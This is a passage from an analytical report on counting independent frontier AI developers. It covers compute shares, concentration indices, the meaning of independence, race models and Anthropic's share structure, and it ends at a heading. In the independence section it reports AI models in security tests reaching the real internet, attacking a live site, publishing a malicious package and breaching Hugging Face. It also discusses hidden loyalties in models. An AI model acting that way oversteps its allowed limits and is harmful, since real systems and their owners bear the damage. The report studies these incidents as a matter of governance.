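The lag rule has a more serious problem if AI starts to speed up AI research, which is how Cotra thinks a lead of a few months could become a vast gap. The rule would be slow to show the gap widening. Suppose a rival is three months behind, which is 3.5 points at the current pace. The leader's AI then doubles its progress to 28 points a year, while the rival continues at 14. After six months, the leader has gained 14 points and the rival 7, so the gap has tripled to 10.5 points. But at its new pace the leader covered those 10.5 points in 4.5 months, so the rival is only 4.5 months behind and still passes a six-month test. If 5 points still meant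 a doubling of METR's time horizon, the leader's model could by then handle tasks about four times as long as the rival's model could.

A count of developers based on how much time they lag behind the best model should also include the gap in points and, ideally, some measure of which developers have the resources to keep up.

### How much compute each developer can use

Computing power is the obvious resource to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much each of the leading US developers can use for research, training and running its models. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. The table below takes the figures for four developers from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains the method, and a rougher estimate for xAI from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't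 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | none given |

The intervals are so wide that the order of the first four is uncertain. A figure of 1.5 million would fit any of them.

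Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips is the most solid, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and got nearly the same number from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It rests mainly on a power capacity figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

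It is hard to work out how much of Google's and Meta's computing goes to their AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were installed and running. Google rents some of its chips to other companies and uses others for products such as advertising. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, probably got a bit less than half of the running chips, though its share could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds. Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, but its systems for recommending posts and advertisements may use as much computing as its AI laboratory does.

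Ownership of computing power is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. Google DeepMind uses less than a third of the computing power Google owns, while cloud companies own virtually all of what OpenAI and Anthropic use. A ranking by ownership would put Google far ahead and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the top two developers on the ECI.

These figures are also about a year old, and OpenAI's computing power has been growing fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power grew about threefold in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of that stock and these rates continue, they will have about 80 percent within five years. That would make it harder for other developers to catch up, even if they are only slightly behind now. xAI has agreed to rent one of its two main data centres to Anthropic, so the gap between those two has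 probably widened.

### New laboratories and rich latecomers

Well-known researchers keep leaving the big developers to start their own laboratories, and investors often fund them before they have built anything. So far these laboratories add at most one to the count. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its two Inkling models in July 2026. The better one scored 150.17, just enough to count at twelve months on 1 September. By 7 October the score to match had risen to 150.29, so Thinking Machines would have dropped out unless it had released a better model. Discovery Loop, another new laboratory, has no model in the September table, so it doesn't count at any lag.

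Much older companies haven't reached the front through money alone either. Amazon's only model in the table, from December 2024, scores below the original GPT-4. Microsoft's best model, also from December 2024, is about two years behind. However, Epoch AI thinks either company may now have a lot of computing power for its own frontier work.

But a count should not ignore a laboratory just because its current model is poor. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model on the ECI was still Llama 4 Maverick, which was a year old and almost 19 months behind the frontier. By then Meta had spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and had hired many researchers from its rivals. The next day it released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind. A count limited to developers within twelve months of the frontier would have added Meta overnight, though Meta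 had been building the new model for months.

Such cases are probably best kept on a separate list of potential entrants. A laboratory should go on this list if it has the chips for a very large training run, people who have done one before, and a stated plan to compete. It shouldn't count as a rival to the leaders yet, because nobody can buy its model as an alternative to theirs or use it to check them. Someone estimating how many frontier developers there will be in a year should look at both lists and consider that some potential entrants may never release a competitive model.

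## How do concentration indices turn unequal developers into an effective number?

A head count gives the developer that leads the field the same weight as one that only just makes the list. Economists get round this by giving every firm a share of the market and summarising all the shares in one figure. The most common summary is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

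Each s is one firm's share as a fraction, and the shares add up to 1. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Because the index squares each share, a firm with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600 points, while a firm with 4 percent adds 16.

Without the factor of 10,000, the sum of the squares is the chance that two randomly chosen units of whatever the shares measure, such as two sales or two chips, belong to the same firm. With n equal firms that chance is one in n, so the effective number, 10,000 divided by the HHI, is the number of equal firms that would give the same concentration. The economist M. A. Adelman proposed this interpretation in 1969, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the supply-chain preprint by Piyush Akimitsu.

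Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the effective number is 10,000 / 3,000, or about 3.3. This means the market is about as concentrated as one divided equally among 3.3 developers.

### Hill numbers

The effective number belongs to a family of measures that ecologists use to count species, known as Hill numbers after Mark Hill, who described them in 1973. Each has an order, q:

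Hill number of order q = (s₁^q + s₂^q + … + sₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At order 0, every developer with a nonzero share counts as 1, so the result is the ordinary head count. Order 2 gives the reciprocal of the HHI. The formula is undefined at order 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the entropy, −(s₁ ln s₁ + … + sₙ ln sₙ). The entropy measures how hard it is to guess which developer a random unit belongs to. At very high orders, the largest developer almost entirely determines the result, which approaches 1 divided by that developer's share.

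| Shares of four developers | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Limit at high orders | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2,500 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3,000 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7,300 |

The best order depends on what a small developer can do. If even a small developer could inspect a suspect model and publish its findings, order 0 is a reasonable choice. If the question is who could pay for next year's largest training run, small developers hardly matter and order 2 is better.

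Political scientists also use order 2. In 1979 Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera used it to calculate an effective number of parties from shares of votes or seats. A parliament with seven parties, two with 45 percent of the seats each and five with 2 percent each, has an effective number of about 2.5, which is closer than seven to how most people would describe it.

### The 1,800 mark

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms. They set this threshold in their 2023 merger guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the 2010 guidelines had put it at 2,500, or four equal firms.

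When deciding which mergers to challenge, the agencies follow the 2023 guidelines and presume a merger is harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so combining firms with 10 and 6 percent would add 120 points. If no firms merge, the HHI can stay far above 1,800 for decades without any of them breaking a rule.

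The guidelines are about competition, and so mainly about prices, quality and wages. They weren't written to judge whether several AI developers could restrain one another or a government. Five equal developers would score 2,000, which the agencies consider highly concentrated, but someone worried about a single company seizing power might be relieved to have five. Even for prices, the HHI is only a first screen. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a high figure can result from efficient firms winning customers, and adds that a firm with a large share may be unable to raise prices if others can easily enter.

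### Released models and OpenRouter traffic

Akimitsu reports an HHI of around 490 based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, which is equivalent to about 20 effective developers. The HHI based on usage of OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, was 1,149 on 20 July 2026, or about 8.7 effective developers. The largest developer had 19 percent of the traffic and no other reached 16 percent. Both indices are well below 1,800, and Akimitsu concludes that the model layer is competitive among firms. However, his release data for the first part of 2026 give an index of about 5,500 when grouped by country.

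The release figure defines the frontier very broadly. It covers 164 models from 2025, whereas Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gained only 12 in the first half of that year. An HHI of 490 also gives an effective number of about 20.4. Since an effective number can't exceed the head count, there must be more than twenty developers, but only ten were within twelve months of the best model in September 2026.

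Akimitsu himself acknowledges that a concentration figure is misleading when it covers products that buyers can't substitute for one another. He cites research finding that product markets in the United States became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 while local markets became less so. A customer who needs the best available model may not be able to substitute one from a year ago. An index that includes dozens of weaker models may therefore accurately measure concentration in the AI market as a whole but be of little use for measuring it at the frontier.

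Developers also get more credit in a count of releases if they split up their products. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, Terra and Luna. A week later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores higher than Luna on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI gets three times as much credit as Moonshot for that month, but they would have got equal credit if OpenAI had released only Sol, the best of its three.

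Akimitsu's sample for 2026 is thinner still, with only 23 models up to July, and he calls the year provisional. Epoch AI lists more than 50 models with ECI scores from the same months, so the drop from 164 probably reflects slow data entry, at least in part.

OpenRouter's traffic is a better measure of what people use, but it leaves out anyone who opens ChatGPT or pays Anthropic directly. Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, yet Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Cheap models can attract a lot of traffic and earn little money, so a developer's share of OpenRouter's traffic doesn't measure its share of the industry's resources. Akimitsu calls the traffic figure a proxy and warns that it changes from month to month.

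Another reason to treat 8.7 as an upper limit is that OpenRouter groups its smallest providers together, and Akimitsu doesn't square their combined share. This in effect assumes that the group consists of countless tiny firms. Any other split would raise the HHI and lower the effective number.

### An index of relationships

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effective number, but it describes a network of relationships between organisations. The researchers started with 36 model providers, searched Google for news about each one month by month, and had a language model extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Among companies, the effective number is 51 for the whole network and 27.6 for ties concerning AI models.

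A company's share here is its share of the relationships. If IBM builds OpenAI's models into its consulting software, the relationship counts for both companies. A multi-billion-dollar investment and a small licensing agreement each count once in a given month. The part of the network that concerns models contains 1,204 companies, including cloud providers and customers, so 27.6 isn't an effective number of developers. Cen and colleagues point out that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

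Cen and colleagues also report that the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, has risen since late 2023 along with the effective number, and they interpret this as rising concentration. But a higher effective number means a lower HHI, and so less concentration on that measure. The Gini coefficient and the effective number can both rise when many small companies join a network, because the newcomers make it more unequal without increasing the largest companies' shares. The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to how many developers could act as a check on one another, because it is zero for any number of equal developers, whether two or two hundred.

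### Effective developers by computing power

A developer's share of computing power is closer to a measure of what it could do next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, and the estimates total about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI had 28 percent of the total, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and xAI 10, based on a median estimate of 615,000 for xAI.

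These shares give an HHI of about 2,220 and an effective number of 4.5. The effective number is 4.7 at order 1 and 3.5 at very high orders. The choice of order makes little difference because the five developers are fairly similar in size. If Meta's and xAI's laboratories merged, the HHI would rise by more than 300 points and the effective number would fall to 3.9.

Uncertainty in the estimates is a bigger problem. If each developer's computing power could be anywhere in Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, the effective number could range from 3.6 to 4.9, though either extreme would require several errors that push it in the same direction. The result also depends on which chips count as OpenAI's. Epoch AI leaves out the chips used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own supply. Adding a full quarter would lower the effective number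 to about 4.3.

An effective number of 4.5 out of five indicates fairly equal shares, but only among the five developers Epoch AI chose to study. Epoch AI (2026) believes these five had the most computing power of any developers in 2025 and 2026, and says it has covered only American developers so far mainly because it knows the American industry better. Adding smaller developers wouldn't change the result much. Five more with 100,000 H100 equivalents each would double the head count to ten but raise the effective number only to 5.2. The main advantage of the effective number over a head count is that nobody has to decide exactly which small developers to include.

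The choice of total matters far more. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the five developers used about 38 percent of them. If their shares are measured against this world total, and the other 62 percent belongs to countless tiny users, the effective number rises to 31. If a single user had all of the 62 percent, it would be 2.4. Neither assumption is realistic, but the five developers have the same chips in every case. A total limited to frontier developers makes more sense for judging who can train frontier models, because a bank or an advertising system can't quickly turn its chips into a rival laboratory.

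The figures are also a year old. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If their computing power grew at those rates during 2026 while that of the other three doubled, the effective number would fall from 4.5 to 4.1 without any developer dropping out. The computing power xAI uses might not have doubled, because its parent, SpaceX, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. The formula would still count all five developers as entirely separate, regardless of who owned the computers they used.

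### Why a capability score is not a share

Applying the same formula to capability scores adds almost nothing to a head count. The eleven developers in the September 2026 table had best ECI scores from 147.76 (MiniMax) to 162.48 (Anthropic). Treating each score as a share of the total gives an effective number of 10.99.

The result is meaningless because zero on the ECI doesn't mean zero capability. Epoch AI says that a score means nothing by itself, and Epoch could have set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150. Anthropic's best model would then score 62.48, which is 25 percent more than GPT-5 instead of 8 percent more, even though neither model had changed. Similarly, a day at 20 degrees Celsius is 10 degrees warmer than a day at 10, but it isn't twice as hot.

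The scale does allow comparisons of differences, so one could subtract a baseline from each score and ignore developers below it, but the baseline is hard to choose.

| Baseline | ECI score subtracted | Developers above it | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 | 11.0 |
| Original GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.19 | 11 | 10.8 |
| World's best on 1 September 2025 | 150.00 | 10 | 7.6 |
| World's best on 1 March 2026 | 156.22 | 5 | 2.7 |

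The effective number of developers falls from eleven to fewer than three when the baseline changes, even though the models stay the same. Each baseline implies a view about which capabilities matter. Subtracting GPT-4's score treats everything learned since March 2023 as valuable, while subtracting the record from six months earlier, in March 2026, treats anything already possible then as worthless. Someone who wants to know whether hospitals could find another adequate supplier might choose the GPT-4 baseline, while someone worried about a new capability for cyberattacks would have more reason to choose the March 2026 one.

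Subtracting a baseline fixes one fault of a simple cut-off, which is that a small change in one developer's score can change the count by a whole developer. A slightly better score for xAI would have raised the six-month head count from five to six, but the effective number would have stayed at 2.7 because a developer just above the baseline gets almost no share.

One could instead convert the scores into a quantity with a natural zero, such as METR's time horizon. The horizon roughly doubled with every 5 points when Epoch AI launched the index. If it still did, weighting the eleven developers by their horizons would give an effective number of 8.3. But the choice of weights would still be arbitrary, because a model that handles tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much, or ten times as much if only the longer tasks include running a research project. With weights that double every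 2.5 points, the effective number falls to 4.8.

### Time in the lead

Time at the top of the ECI is easier to divide into shares. From February 2024 to 1 September 2026, OpenAI led for 73 percent of the time, Anthropic for 23 percent and Google for 4 percent, which gives an HHI of about 5,900 and an effective number of 1.7. The effective number for the last twelve months of that period was 1.8, so the result doesn't depend much on whether the record covers one year or two and a half. For the final two months it was exactly 1, because Anthropic led throughout.

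A developer in second place adds nothing to the measure, however small the gap. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on 1 September was 0.77 points, and Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for their best models overlap almost completely, so OpenAI may have been ahead. A few days later, the two companies' newest models tied on Artificial Analysis's own index. Anyone choosing a supplier, or looking for a company able to examine Anthropic's model, would still have considered OpenAI.

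But a small lead may matter more than any of these calculations show. If AI takes over most AI research, as Cotra expects it could, whoever is slightly ahead then might pull away from the rest. Similarly, when two parties hold 51 and 49 percent of the seats in a parliament, the effective number of parties is 2.0, but the larger party can pass any ordinary law by itself. Raising the order of the Hill number barely changes the result, since its limit is 1/0.51, or 1.96.

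Political scientists have other measures for this, such as the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a party's votes decide the outcome. In this parliament it gives the larger party all the power. But applying it requires knowing the rule that turns seats into decisions, and nobody knows the equivalent rule for AI. The lead on the ECI passed between developers nine times from February 2024 to September 2026, so a small lead wasn't decisive then. This is weaker evidence about a period when the leader's own models do most of the work of extending its lead.

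## What must independence mean for different risks?

Two developers can be independent for one event but not for another. Whether Anthropic is independent therefore depends on which other developers and which event we mean. The five imaginary companies with one landlord, for example, could count as five developers for one risk and as one for another.

### Control and chance

"Independence" also has two senses. Two developers have independence of control over a decision if no single party can direct both of them in making it. That party could be an owner, a government, a supplier or one of the two developers. If it can direct both, they lack independence of control even if it has never tried to.

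Statistical independence is about failures. Developers A and B fail independently over some period if

P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails)

The left side is the probability that B fails, given that A has failed. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of a serious security breach this year. The two are independent for that event if news of a breach at A leaves B's chance at 5 percent, but not if a well-informed observer would now put it at 30 percent. They can be dependent even if A's failure doesn't cause B's, since both may have the same faulty part and A's may have broken first.

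In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were under separate control, but the breaches they disclosed were not statistically independent. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before release, built an exercise in which a model had to help a malicious employee break into a fictional company's database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers invented the company's name without realising that it matched a real web domain. The test machines had internet access, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed the breaches at all four developers to this one issue.

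None of the four could give orders to another, and Irregular couldn't give orders to any of them. The US government might have been able to, but it didn't design the test. Yet once one of Irregular's customers had found a breach, a breach at the others seemed much more likely. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all involving Irregular's environment. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts identified four evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet, all built by Irregular. If the main cause had been something about Claude, we might have expected at least a few cases in other test environments.

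Irregular, which has a commercial interest in how people describe the episode, said that the incidents involved no sophisticated hacking. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of what one of its models did. He also notes that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that summer had a different cause, so not every incident can be attributed to one supplier. The models affected by the shared fault also behaved differently. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, whereas Google says Gemini stopped its hacking attempts on its own (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*).

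In the reverse case, suppose one family buys Alder and Birch, two of the imaginary companies that shared a landlord, moves them to different countries and gives them different chips, training data, methods and testers. We could then infer almost nothing about Birch from a bug at Alder, but the family could still order both companies to drop the same safety test. The two companies are statistically independent for accidents, though not for anything the family might order. If Alder's model turned out to be secretly loyal to the family, that would be a strong reason to suspect Birch's model too.

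Shared control can cause correlated failures, but it needs a separate definition because unused power doesn't show up in the record of failures. An investor able to replace both companies' boards might do nothing for ten years, and the companies' failures would look unrelated until it acted.

### What each risk requires

If the leaders of one developer try to seize power, the other developers protect against this only if they are able and willing to resist. To be able to resist, they need comparable capability because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns, very fast progress could let the first project to build AGI determine what happens next for the world.

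A capable rival must also be able to keep working after the plotters turn against it, which it can't if it rents its machines from them. And it has to want to resist. Having different owners makes refusal possible, but a rival's chief executive might prefer a share of what the plotters gain. Statistical independence matters when a rival uses a model to inspect the suspect one, because the two must not have the same hidden loyalty.

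The obvious protection against a state is a developer whose staff, weights and data centres are all beyond that state's reach. Such a developer can refuse the state's orders, but it may not be able to do much for the people living there, especially if the government blocks its services. A domestic company is easier to coerce but better placed to expose what is happening. A country with only one of these protections is probably less safe than one with both.

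Someone worried about losing supply, such as the hospital that wants a backup, needs a second developer that can take over the work the same day. That developer must be operating, have spare machines and be willing to do the job. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used an open-weight model from Z.ai to investigate the attack and patch its systems because it couldn't rely on an American model. Hugging Face had no usable American supplier for this job, even though several American developers were still in business and had stronger models.

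Statistical independence is what matters for the risk that several models share a technical fault or acquire a tendency towards misalignment in the same way. Ownership affects this risk mainly if an owner makes its companies use the same methods. But separate control can help people find the fault. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If they had been one company, it might have investigated its own accident just as thoroughly, but no outside disclosure would have prompted the search.

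Joint market power means that several sellers can together keep prices high or quality low. They might agree to do so, or an investor with large stakes in several of them might discourage each from taking the others' customers. Sellers with no ties can also do this if there are few of them and each expects the others to match any price cut. Independence of control is therefore necessary for competition but doesn't guarantee it. However, rivals don't need to be at the frontier. A model from last year may be good enough for most customers, which would limit what the leaders can charge them.

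### When independence makes matters worse

When AI developers race, part of the danger is that each is free to ignore the harm it may do to the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that each decide how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each laboratory profits from arriving first and ignores the losses its speed may inflict on the others, so it goes faster than they would jointly choose.

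In Gan's main example, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint returns, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of the competition until the model's laboratories raced at the assumed speed, so these numbers aren't forecasts.

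In the model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. But if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and they all slow to the coordinated pace. Immediate publication therefore removes the race in the model, along with nearly all technical independence. Gan cautions that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

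A tie has this effect only if it bears on speed. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but has no terms on how fast the companies may develop AI. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

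Developers may not need a common boss to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time and risk disaster once their technology gets ahead of safety research. In one result, equally advanced firms both pause if their technology is only slightly ahead of safety research, but race if it is far ahead. The threat of a future race can give both firms a reason to hold back now.

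Firms will find it harder to stop together if they can't see what the others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. With poor monitoring, the result is a war of attrition, where each firm holds out in the hope that its rivals will give up first. A reliable view of each other's progress might therefore help firms stop together, as a common owner could, but with less concentration of power. Firms may also act more safely if none is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people choosing between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option.

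A joint pause and price-fixing, a use of market power, both require rivals to hold back together, so a tie that makes one easier will often make the other easier too.

### Three questions for any pair

For any two developers, these requirements come down to three questions:

1. Could one refuse what the other accepts?
2. Could one continue if the other stopped?
3. Would both fail from one cause?

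Whether a developer could refuse a request depends on who makes it and what they want. A developer might easily turn down a shareholder's request to skip a test but have no lawful way to turn down the same request from a minister. The ability to refuse protects against a seizure of power or a price-fixing scheme, but it is a weakness in a race, where a developer can ruin a common pause by refusing to join it.

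Whether one developer could continue if another stopped has to be asked in both directions. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Anthropic would lose some of its machines if SpaceX and xAI shut down together, and SpaceX would lose a tenant if Anthropic shut down. Whether a single cause could stop both developers is the same question in either direction, but the answer can depend on the cause. A flood might stop both when a software bug would not.

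Assessing pairs can also make a larger group look safer than it is. Suppose two developers rent data centres from the same landlord, and the only spare data centre has room for just one of them. Either could continue if it alone had to move, but if the landlord failed, both would have to move and only one could continue.

The table shows how much each kind of tie matters for each risk. "Strong" means the tie alone could cancel most of the protection a second developer offers, and "partial" means it could do so in some circumstances. The entries are judgements about how a substantial tie, such as an investor with real voting power, would work.

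| Risk | Shared owner | Shared data centres or chips | Training on a rival's outputs | Building on a rival's open weights | Shared methods or testers | Same government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's leaders seize power | strong | strong | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| A state takes over | partial | strong | weak | can help | weak | strong |
| Customers lose supply | partial | strong | weak | can help | partial | partial |
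| Shared fault or misalignment | weak | partial | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Joint market power | strong | partial | weak | can help | weak | weak |
| Race | can help | can help | either way | either way | can help | can help |

Open weights can help in three of the rows because a downloaded copy keeps working after its maker closes or receives an order, and because many companies can sell access to the same model. Their effect on a race is less clear, because a leader whose advances spread quickly gains less from being first, but more developers can keep competing. A shared tester is a danger when its equipment is faulty, as Irregular's was, but it could also give rivals reliable information about one another, which would make a pause easier to maintain.

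### Is formal separation enough?

One could object that all this is unnecessary, because separate companies have separate directors, competition law forbids them to collude, and each would profit from exposing another's misconduct. This objection has some merit. Forethought argues that a single merged project's internal checks would be a matter of policy, and so easier to abandon than restraints that come from the need to survive competition.

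But law and rivalry deal with only some of the risks. Competition law can stop two companies from fixing prices, but it can't remove a bug they both have. A government that wants to take over can use the law to give its orders. And in a race, rivalry drives the companies to take risks.

Rivalry between developers doesn't reliably expose problems. Irregular told the affected developers about the breaches in late July, according to Constantin. On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular wouldn't say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same problem. Google confirmed its incidents only in mid-September, after press reports. Irregular says it waited for its customers' statements before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. That is normal for a supplier, but a firm working for four rivals may know something about all of them and have good commercial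 reasons to keep quiet.

### Is any company independent?

The opposite objection is that no developer could pass such a test, because all firms in a modern economy use the same banks, power grids and undersea cables. If every tie counts, the standard can't distinguish one developer from another.

However, ties differ in whether anyone can use them, how quickly, and who could do so. An investor with no votes may have no way to direct the companies it invests in. A developer can block a rival from collecting more of its model's outputs, but it can't remove what the rival's finished model has already learned from them. A landlord with access to the machines could switch them off in minutes, even if a court later ruled that it had broken the contract. If a chip designer refuses new orders, its customer's existing chips keep running, which gives the customer some time to find another supplier.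 An electricity company usually has no stake in which AI developer wins, but a landlord that trains its own models does.

Sharing a power grid makes two developers only slightly less independent if the risk is a coup by a developer's leaders, but much less independent if the risk is a blackout. Two developers on the same grid are less independent for a blackout than two on different continents, so the standard for independence does distinguish between real cases.

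This reply works better for control than for accidents, because a fault can spread through a tie that nobody is deliberately using. With accidents, how far the fault can spread before anyone notices matters more. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That helps explain why breaches from the spring went unnoticed until July, by which time the fault had affected models from four companies.

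## Does shared ownership join rival developers?

Google competes with Anthropic and owns 13.4 percent of it. Amazon, which also sells its own AI models, owns 14.6 percent. Neither company's shares carry ordinary votes. Judging such a tie requires separating the owner's financial interest (its share of the profits) from its control (its say in decisions). A financial interest in a rival gives the owner a reason to compete less hard against it, and control lets the owner tell the rival what to do.

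### Who owns Anthropic, and who votes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. US law requires a company to publish its finances and ownership in a registration statement, called an S-1, before such a sale, so Anthropic's ownership is now unusually well documented. The two stakes above come from the final prospectus, as cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Asianet Newsable reported that an amendment filed two days earlier had projected slightly larger stakes, 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google.

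Amazon's financial interest is larger than its shareholding because it also has convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at a preset price. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent (23.8 percent in the amendment). Amazon can convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, and it chose not to waive this cap for the flotation. But Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, while the public paid $83. Because the conversion prices are so low, the notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares would, so 23.6 percent is the better estimate of how much Amazon benefits when Anthropic does well. Google has its own cap of 14.99 percent.

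Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent on general matters |
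| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specific matters |

The co-founders decide by majority how to vote their 50.1 percent, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four could outvote someone who bought every Class A share on the market. If the co-founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

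The trust's job is to choose directors who will balance profit against Anthropic's stated public mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust doesn't run Anthropic from day to day, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

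The founders can also lose their special share. If fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A holders would then decide general matters, while the trust would keep its right to appoint directors. Amazon and Google still wouldn't have votes, because their shares generally become Class A only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

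These rules protect Anthropic substantially from its rivals, but much less from its own leaders. The chief executive needs only three allies to win a shareholder vote, so the rules may not reassure someone who worries that a chief executive will misuse a powerful model. The trust is the main check on this, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

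On the day of the flotation, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC together also bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, the other six together bought only about 1 percent of the company. Several of these companies sell Anthropic chips or computing, and Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* mentions the resulting concern about circular financing, where a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

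### OpenAI and the investors who back several developers

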